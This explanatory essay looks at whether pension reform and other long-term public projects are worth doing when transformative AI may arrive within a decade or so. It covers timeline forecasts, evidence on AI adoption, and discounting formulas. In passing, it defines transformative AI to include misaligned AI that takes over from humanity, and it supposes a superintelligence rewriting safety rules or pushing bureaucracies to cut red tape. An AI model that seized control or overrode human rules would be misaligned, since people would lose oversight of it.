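# Long-term planning and institutional reform when transformative AI may be a decade away

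## What is the question, and how soon might AI transform society?

Long-term planning is public or philanthropic effort whose main benefits come ten or more years after its costs. Pension reform is a standard example. Suppose a government decides in 2026 to raise the retirement age in small steps until 2056. Voters are angry straight away, but the government saves very little in the first few years and collects most of the savings in the 2040s and 2050s. Ministers planning that far ahead have always had to guess at birth rates, interest rates and wars. They now also have to guess at artificial intelligence, because many researchers, forecasters and company heads expect AI to transform society well before 2056, and some expect it before 2030. If they are right, the pension system may no longer exist in a recognisable form when the savings come in. Citizens might be far richer by then, or mostly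 out of work, or no longer in control of their own governments.

Arguments about a reform like this tend to mix up two questions. The first is whether benefits in the 2050s should still carry much weight. The second is whether to spend the years before AI arrives containing the most urgent dangers or rebuilding the institutions and values that keep producing them. Answering one doesn't settle the other. A minister could disregard the pension savings entirely and still want to rewrite the constitution, because the institutions a country has when AI arrives may become fixed for a very long time (usually called lock-in). Another minister could value the 2050s as highly as the present and still assign every spare official to preventing a nuclear war this decade, because such a war would destroy the later benefits too.

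### The main terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation as a whole. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend); AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable; and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold with planning in mind. A plan that produces results before that point has a fair chance of working as intended, while one that takes longer will probably be heavily disrupted. Ord compares the blurry threshold to the edge of a cloud that hikers are climbing into. They can't tell exactly when they enter it, but they are still right to plan for it beforehand.

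An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2038 has given two points on a timeline. In conversation, people usually quote only the 50% point, the median.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would be the clearest example, but a worldwide dictatorship that never ended would also count, even if it killed no one.

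Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes "state risks" from "step risks", which Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls state risks and transition risks. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, at an illustrative half a percent a year, the total risk of nuclear war would be about 14% over thirty years and 7% over fifteen, so leaving the dangerous condition sooner helps a great deal. Transition risk comes from moving between conditions, such as from a world without superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything) to a world with it. Moving faster reduces this risk much less. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

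Stabilisation covers measures that can take effect within months or a few years and contain a danger without changing underlying institutions or values. A crisis hotline between two nuclear powers is one example. Deep reform is lasting change to constitutions, decision procedures, incentives or widely held values, such as a constitutional amendment letting an independent body veto laws that burden future generations.

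### Forecasts as distributions

Ord's timeline for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He also reports the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo was forecasting a slightly different milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His distribution peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050.

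The peak is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which arrival becomes as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival has a 10% chance to the year by which it has a 90% chance, leaving a 20% chance that arrival falls outside it. For AI, the peak comes before the median because arrival cannot happen earlier than today but could happen very late, which gives the curve a steep front and a long tail. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year but put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. Ord converts the same curve into chances by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

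For the pension minister, the chance that AI arrives late matters more than the most likely arrival year. Suppose the reform starts to save serious money in early 2037. On Kokotajlo's figures, there is about a one in four chance that this happens before expert-level AI arrives. On Ord's figures, which use his own milestone, the odds are slightly better than even. A minister who heard only "2028" or only "2030" could not work out these odds.

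Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Some warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, and others reply that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true on Ord's own distribution. People still disagree, but the range of their forecasts has narrowed and moved closer to the present. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ord's example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045, still eleven years before the pension reform ends.

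Two further sets of forecasts from 2026 show how much the spread varies from person to person. In June, the blogger Scott Alexander forecast when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave separate dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

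| Forecaster | Milestone | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2029 (10%) | 2038 | about 2126 (90%) |
| Kokotajlo, reported by Ord | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 (10%) | 2030 | after 2050 (90%) |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | January 2027 (10%) | November 2027 | April 2030 (90%) |
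| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2027 (10%) | January 2029 | January 2050 (90%) |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | June 2027 (10%) | January 2030 | October 2070 (90%) |

The last three rows come from colleagues who share a model and debate one another as part of their job. Their early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are forty years apart.

### Which way the forecasts have moved

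In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The biggest jump came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The earlier Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reported gave 27% for the same milestone, with a later deadline. All of these estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows development,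 which is a large assumption for a government to adopt, since governments are among those who could slow it.

Forecasts can also reverse direction. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 some years ago (for a related milestone), then moved later, and has now moved earlier again. Some people who take the prospect seriously think the November revisions went too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and worries that others now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

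The main cause of the November jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This alarmed forecasters because it suggested a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research again. If the loop is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress that begins when AI automates research. Before the assessment, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large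 by November 2026 below 4%.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI used a metric similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

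AI could automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. A twofold speed-up from extra AI labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power blocks such gains from the start, but the shortage could still limit progress later, once there is plenty of AI labour and too few chips to run its experiments. In that case, AI might automate AI research soon but transform society much more slowly.

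### The evidence on pace

METR's best-known measure avoids the problem of redaction because it uses public models. METR's staff time skilled humans on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to an AI model. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, or rising eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

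METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings contain a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

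A harder problem is that the tasks on which AI has long time horizons have answers that a computer can check, and much real work does not. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is widening.

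Naam makes a good point about the level of performance, but it gives less reason to be relaxed about the trend, because OpenAI's own numbers also rose quickly. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to about 46% on those two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Past forecasts also give reason to favour earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a little. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026,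 and the two companies passed that by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

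Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This bears more directly on pensions, which depend on wages, taxes and lifespans. Those change when people put AI to use, which can be years after someone builds it. Alexander therefore separately estimates the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts under three years and a 50% chance that it lasts under ten. As a rough first estimate, adding his two medians gives a date in the mid-2040s. By then the government that began its reform in 2026 would be about two-thirds of the way through, with many of the savings still to come.

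## Why would near-term AI make long-run problems not worth planning for?

Demographers routinely project populations to 2100, and by 2022 their projections were adding to public worry about falling birth rates. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander (2022) ended his reply to that worry by writing that "2100 is not a real year" and that people make a mistake by thinking about it at all. Unless something else killed everyone first, he expected a technological singularity before then, after which things would be so profoundly different that speculating about them now is a waste of time. He thought AI would probably cause it, and that genetic engineering for intelligence would if AI didn't. He put the chance that neither would at 5 to 10%. Even 2050 was starting to seem unreal to him, and he gave only even odds that it "happens" in any sense that would make predictions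 about it worth writing down.

Alexander also argued that even without a singularity, technology will probably change enough to make underpopulation a strange thing to have worried about. He compared worrying about underpopulation in 2100 to worrying about underpopulation on Mars.

The economist Scott Sumner makes the same point about forecasting in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*. He thinks AI may hide the future of every social trend, as a black hole's event horizon hides whatever lies behind it. He considers three scenarios. In the first, AI progress slows dramatically. In the second, superintelligence stays out of reach, but billions of robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs. In the third, superintelligence arrives and moves the world in a direction he can't imagine. He is most struck by how extreme even the second scenario is, since almost everyone in it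 could live like a billionaire. He has no idea whether such people would have more or fewer children than people do today.

Sumner observes that many AI experts think AI will almost certainly bring enormous wealth, and that some of those who disagree predict human extinction. Neither group, he says, has much reason to worry about public debt. But he compares AI wealth to a lottery win, and thinks a government shouldn't budget as if it will win.

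Alexander's claim is stronger than Sumner's. If nobody can forecast birth rates after AI arrives, they might recover by themselves or fall much further, so the size of the problem is uncertain but not necessarily small. This uncertainty is a strong reason against measures that could turn out either helpful or harmful. A subsidy for large families might help in one future and do harm in another, so its expected benefit past the horizon could be close to zero. The uncertainty is a weaker reason against paying down debt, which would rarely leave a later government worse off. Dismissing a problem altogether requires believing, as Alexander does, that AI will leave nothing of it to plan for.

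### The argument in four premises

Neither writer sets the argument out in steps. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. AI will probably transform society before the problem reaches its worst.
2. When it does, it will either solve the problem or make it irrelevant, whether the outcome is good or catastrophic.
3. Work done on the problem now will add little to what comes afterwards.
4. Effort is scarce, so it should go where it makes more difference.

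The argument is appealing largely because it doesn't require a planner to predict whether AI will turn out well. Take the pension reform that ends in 2056. If AI goes well, the country will be rich enough to support its old people many times over. If AI goes catastrophically, there may be no pensioners left, or no government to pay them. Either way, the government will have angered its voters for savings from the 2050s that turn out to be worthless.

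Premise 3 is a separate claim because work on a problem can stay useful after the problem disappears. A pension commission, for example, might leave behind a finance ministry that has become good at long-term decisions. Work can also lose its value while the problem remains. Poverty in old age might persist after AI arrives, while the reformed pension rules fail because too few people earn wages to pay the contributions.

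### The date is uncertain

For a problem that peaks in 2100, it is hard to dispute that transformative AI will probably arrive first. Alexander thought a world without some kind of singularity by then was very unlikely, and AI forecasts have mostly moved earlier since he wrote. But in 2022 he put the odds of one by 2050 at about even, and a problem that does most of its damage in the 2030s has a fair chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives. Problems also cause harm before they peak. A shortage of workers, for example, harms a country for decades before it reaches its worst point.

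The futures in which AI comes late also matter more than their probability suggests, because those are the ones in which neglecting long-run problems does serious harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* applies this argument to entitlements, the US term for benefits such as state pensions and health care for the old. It uses a table by the economist Arnold Kling to compare outcomes depending on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work) arrives and whether the government cuts entitlements. If AGI arrives after cuts, prudent households can pay for their own retirement out of high incomes. If it arrives without cuts, the welfare state becomes affordable. If AGI never arrives, the predicted result is economic and political collapse if entitlements stay on their present course, but only low growth if they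 are cut. Cutting entitlements therefore works like insurance, because it has a downside in every future but prevents collapse if AGI never arrives.

A believer in short timelines might answer that governments can start work in 2040 if AI still hasn't come. That makes sense for problems that will be no harder to fix then, but others get harder with every year of delay. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander helped to write, lists problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled decades ago, including antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing. It argues that some common-sense steps can be worth taking now even if a crisis is 25 to 200 years away, although the benefits shrink as the crisis gets harder to foresee. The piece defends early preparation for superintelligence, but its reasoning applies equally to falling birth rates if superintelligence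 comes late.

### Futures between abundance and catastrophe

Premise 2 has a larger gap, because in many possible futures AI is extremely capable and people still have to collect taxes, staff hospitals and pay pensions. Sumner's robot economy could be one of them. It would produce more than enough for the old, but a pension system funded from wages would lose its income, and somebody would have to decide who receives what the robots make. Sumner imagines a universal basic income that makes everyone a billionaire, which assumes that this political decision has already been made.

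The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed account of a middle future, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy on a timescale of decades. The prediction doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. It rests on a distinction between four stages:

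- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision to use a product.
- Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads and organisations adapt to it.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. The language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, then individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and eventually software tailored to each person. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives a similar example from law. A new language model is invention, a legal research tool built on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion, which has barely begun.

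A different constraint limits the speed of each stage. Turning a capable model into a dependable product can take years if mistakes are serious. Developers of self-driving cars improved them by collecting data on real roads, but safety limited how much they could expand the driving in each round, and the process took over two decades. Users then need time to learn the product. Changes to laws and organisations are the slowest because many parties have to agree on them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the pair's restatement of their case, cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the consequences of failing to modernise it.

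AI is adopted even more slowly for high-stakes decisions. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, largely because newer models are harder to test for safety. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

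All of these limits lie outside the AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that even AI capable of improving its own design would not transform society quickly. A better design doesn't change liability law or retrain hospital staff. If they are right, AI will still be spreading through the economy in the 2040s, and the country will need its pension savings then.

The best answer to the objection that institutions adopt AI slowly comes from the AI Futures Project, which argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI changes things, not the most cautious. While hospitals struggled with sepsis predictors, doctors started using ChatGPT themselves. In one study the project cites, 76% of them were using it for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve. But the adopters that matter most in the project's scenario are AI companies, governments and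 armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models, so little stops them from automating AI research. If that leads to superintelligence, the companies can use it against the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. On this view, slow adoption by pension offices and hospitals would not delay the transformation.

This reply shifts the dispute to whether a feedback loop inside a few companies can produce AI powerful enough to overcome obstacles everywhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore some evidence against them. In their favour, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that when leading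 AI agents did open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They now say they take self-improvement seriously and want to measure it, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The two camps disagree about current AI use almost as much as about the future. Enthusiasts often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. The guide replies that it apparently took about another year to reach 200 million, and that access to a tool is weak evidence of how much people use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey that the guide cites, a majority of doctors used AI, but for many that meant transcribing dictated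 notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below the 76% figure, and results depend heavily on what a survey counts as a clinical decision.

Newer figures come from a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reported in December that about 25% of US establishments use AI, an estimate Goldman Sachs based on the survey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share at 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, nearly every US business would be using AI by the mid-2030s. Health care, which ought to be among the slower sectors to adopt AI, was slightly above the average, at 27.6%.

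Larger companies are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive rounds of the survey and found that 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The figures go back no further than November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, so later results may not be fully comparable with these.

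Most of this use is light. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia early that year. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes an OECD survey of over 8,000 employers in 13 countries, which also found that AI has not been an important cause of job losses. In the past year, 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of firms that don't.

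A technology that is about to transform the economy could also produce these figures, even though they seem to favour Narayanan and Kapoor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that weak economic effects fit either slow integration or the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on reorganising before they see gains. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that impacts may be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. People have also taken up AI unusually quickly. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that the share of US employees using AI at work had doubled to 40% in two years, a level the internet took around five years to reach.

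Whether slow diffusion keeps a long-term plan worthwhile depends on how long the delay is and when the plan would produce its benefits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while health care systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years before widespread use. Delays of that length would matter a great deal to a plan that produces its benefits in 2035 but very little to one that does so in 2056. For distant problems, the slow-diffusion objection holds only if diffusion takes the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and nobody has yet observed AI for long enough to confirm that prediction.

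### Work that gains value when AI arrives

Medical research is a counterexample to the premise that work done now adds little later. Kapoor and colleagues consider the hope that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must then pass clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. If the rules stay as they are, promising drugs will pile up waiting for trials. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask whether drug testing can become faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change.

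Suppose a government takes ten years to build a faster system for approving drugs that doctors and patients trust. If AI begins producing good drugs in year nine, the reform is worth far more than it would have been without AI, because many more drugs are waiting for approval. AI would then have strengthened the case for starting early, contrary to the premise. The AI Futures Project could answer that a superintelligence would get the rules changed much faster by itself. Perhaps it would, but patients would still benefit from the reform in the years before that, and the answer assumes that people would let a superintelligence rewrite their safety rules.

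Transformative AI would make some long-term projects less valuable. Raising the retirement age, for example, wouldn't make AI more useful when it arrives, and the savings would matter less if everyone were rich. Planners would have to ask of each project whether AI would replace the work or make it more valuable.

### Scarce effort and Dan Wang's complaint

Scarcity is the easiest premise to accept. Alexander applies it to himself when he declines to spend many "brain cycles" on the unlikely futures without a singularity. The trade-off is real for a small foundation choosing between population research and AI safety, but weaker for a state, which employs thousands of people who cannot easily change subject. A pension actuary whose project is cancelled will probably not become an AI safety researcher. Some long-term measures also draw on resources other than expert time. Raising the retirement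 age takes few researchers but a great deal of political goodwill, so the relevant trade-off is with whatever else the government would use that goodwill for.

The writer Dan Wang, who studies China's technology, has met people who accept this argument. In his *2025 letter*, he recalls someone at a San Francisco party telling him that nobody needs to worry about the future of manufacturing any more, "because AI will solve it for us." At another party, he heard the same about climate change. He complains that belief in superintelligence makes thinking obsessively short-term. In his account, people lose interest in problems of the next five or ten years and care only about political and technological questions that affect the speed of AI development.

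Wang's complaint describes an effect of the argument but doesn't refute it. Anyone who accepts all four premises should lose interest in many slow problems and would say the partygoers were right. But the complaint does show that people now apply the argument to much nearer problems. Alexander was dismissing a date 78 years away. Dismissing problems five years away on the same grounds requires much more confidence about when AI will arrive and how quickly it will take effect.

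Elsewhere in the letter, though, Wang doubts that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough to dominate the world. He thinks Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones and would probably build it soon after. If so, other problems will still matter after superintelligence arrives, and countries will go on competing over how well they use AI. Wang wants the United States to build more power plants, revive manufacturing and help firms use AI. China's electricity generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024. A country can't close a gap like that in a year or two, and data centres make the shortfall matter more.

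### Which premises carry the weight

A planner who accepts that AI will probably come first and that effort is scarce can still have good reason to work on a slow problem. Those two premises only lower its priority, by an amount that depends on when AI arrives and what else the effort could achieve. To justify dropping the problem entirely, the planner must also believe that AI will solve it or make it irrelevant, and that today's work will add little afterwards. Both beliefs are plausible for the pension savings of 2056 if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s and can overcome every obstacle outside the laboratory. They are much less plausible if AI spreads over decades, and the second is wrong for work such as trial reform even if AI arrives when expected.

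## How much should a long project be marked down for the chance that AI arrives first?

If AI may arrive before a project pays off, a planner should give the project less weight. How much less depends on when the benefits come, how likely AI is to arrive before then, and how much of the benefits would survive its arrival. One formula combines these estimates:

Expected value = Σ D(t) × b(t) × [S(t) + k × (1 − S(t))]

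The sign Σ means that the planner works out the rest for each future year and adds up the results.

- t is the number of years from now.
- b(t) is the benefit the project would produce in year t if AI had not arrived.
- D(t) is the ordinary discount factor, meaning how much a benefit in year t counts compared with the same benefit today, leaving AI aside. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, it is about 36% for year 30.
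- S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year t.
- k is the retained share, the fraction of the benefit that remains once AI has arrived.

The term in square brackets is the whole adjustment for AI. The project delivers its full benefit if AI has not arrived by time t, which has probability S(t), and k times that benefit if it has, which has probability 1 − S(t).

If k is 0, the project has no value once AI arrives, as with a scheme that trains people for a job AI then takes over. If k is 1, AI makes no difference to the benefit, so the planner can ignore timelines. If k is above 1, the work becomes more valuable after AI arrives, which could happen if early choices about institutions persist for a very long time.

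Nobody can observe k in advance, so the planner has to average over the ways AI might turn out. For the pension savings due in 2056, suppose that, if AI has arrived by then, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves no pensioners, a 50% chance of such wealth that the savings are worth a tenth as much, and a 30% chance that AI has spread slowly and the savings keep their full value. Then k is (0.2 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 1), or 0.35. Most of that comes from the slow future, so the planner's view in the dispute over how quickly AI spreads has a large effect on k.

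### A book and a pension reform

Toby Ord applies this reasoning to his own work in the Forethought essay on broad timelines. He used to think there was no time to write another book before AI arrived. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, release it and reach readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Even if the book would be useless once AI arrived, it would keep 80% of the value he would expect without that risk. If the book were still a quarter as valuable after AI arrived, its expected value would be 85% of that amount.

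Marking a project down by 20% rarely changes which project is best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

The pension savings are 30 years away, so they lose much more. The simplest calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. With a median of 12 years, as in Ord's forecast, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived halves every 12 years and is about 18% by year 30. With a median of 4 years, as in the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reported, it halves every 4 years and is about 0.6% by year 30. The table gives the share of a year-30 benefit that remains, before ordinary discounting.

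| Median arrival | Yearly chance | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 5.6% | 18% | 59% | 100% | 182% |
| 4 years | 15.9% | 0.6% | 50% | 100% | 199% |

If AI would make a project worthless, the choice of timeline changes the project's estimated value about thirtyfold. But if the project would keep half its benefit after AI arrives, the same choice only lowers the estimate from 59% to 50% of what the project would be worth without AI. People who disagree about a 30-year project may therefore learn more by discussing what AI would do to it than when AI will arrive.

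Ordinary discounting reduces these figures further. At 3.5% a year, 18% becomes about 6%, and 59% becomes about 21%.

Projects that deliver benefits along the way should be marked down less. Suppose a project would produce the same benefit every year for 30 years, but the benefits stop when AI arrives. Before ordinary discounting, its expected value is 46% of the full 30-year total with the 12-year median and about 17% with the 4-year median.

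### Why a constant yearly chance misleads

A constant hazard rate fits few people's forecasts, though it is easy to work with. Ord's 80% interval implies a 10% chance that AI takes more than 100 years, compared with 0.3% under a constant rate with the same median. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 25 years, compared with 1.3% under a constant rate matched to that forecast's median.

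The constant rate is also wrong about the near future, in the opposite direction. It gives a 25% chance of AI within five years, while Ord gives 20%. His figures imply a yearly chance of about 3.5% for the first three years, rising to about 6.5% between years 5 and 12, then averaging below 2% for the rest of the century. Fitting a smooth curve to his figures gives very roughly a 30% chance of no AI by year 30, compared with 18% under the constant rate. If a project pays off in year 30 and AI would make it void, its expected value is therefore about two-thirds higher on Ord's figures.

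The yearly chance of AI arriving falls in later years because forecasters don't know which rate is right, and each year without AI is evidence for the slower ones. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a constant rate with a 4-year median and one with a 40-year median. If AI still hasn't come after 20 years, the fast rate has only about a 4% chance of being right, so the yearly chance of AI is close to the slow rate. Seen from today, the chance of no AI by year 30 is the average of 0.6% and 59%, or 30%. Averaging the two yearly rates first and applying the result for 30 years would give 6%, which is far too low.

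The same result holds in ordinary discounting. If the right discount rate is uncertain, a planner should average the discount factors, not the rates. For distant years, that average depends mostly on the low rates, because the high rates reduce the benefit to almost nothing. As Gollier explains in *Discounting* (2024), Martin Weitzman showed that the correct rate for safe benefits therefore falls as the benefits get further away, towards the lowest rate that might be right. The British government uses a declining schedule partly for this reason. Its rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3% for years 31 to 75, and it eventually drops to 1% for benefits more than 300 years away.

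A planner can avoid the problem by reading S(t) directly off a forecaster's distribution instead of squeezing it into a single yearly rate.

### The Ramsey rule

To calculate D(t), the planner still needs an ordinary discount rate. The usual starting point is a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who published the idea in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which people value wellbeing less merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

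Gollier explains η with two people, John and Croesus. Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy would take one dollar from John to give Croesus more than one. People who don't know which of the two they will be must decide how much Croesus has to gain for them to accept the policy. If they insist on four dollars, η is 2, because each doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by four. If consumption grows at 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so people today are in John's position and people 35 years from now are in Croesus's. An investment should then return at least four dollars in 35 years for each dollar spent today, or 4% a year.

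The British rate of 3.5% comes from a δ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. Gollier would set δ to zero when comparing generations, because he thinks it is wrong to penalise people for being born later. The British Treasury launched a review of its discounting rules in December 2025, and CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommends the same change.

An alternative is to use the interest rate on safe investments, since a government could invest its money there instead. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) identifies problems with both approaches. Market prices may not settle what people owe to later generations, and the Ramsey rule requires ethical judgements that people will keep disagreeing about. They find that several newer methods for combining conflicting ethical views all give very low long-run discount rates for safe benefits.

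Uncertainty about growth also lowers the long-run discount rate. In one of Gollier's examples, η is 2, δ is 0, and the economy has a 90% chance of growing by 2.33% a year forever and a 10% chance of shrinking by 1% a year forever. A certain $1,000 next year is worth $961 today, which implies a discount rate of about 4%. A certain $1,000 in 100 years is worth $9 today if the economy grows and $7,389 if it shrinks, because people would then be much poorer and need the money more. The probability-weighted average is $747, which implies a rate of 0.29%.

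### Should AI raise interest rates?

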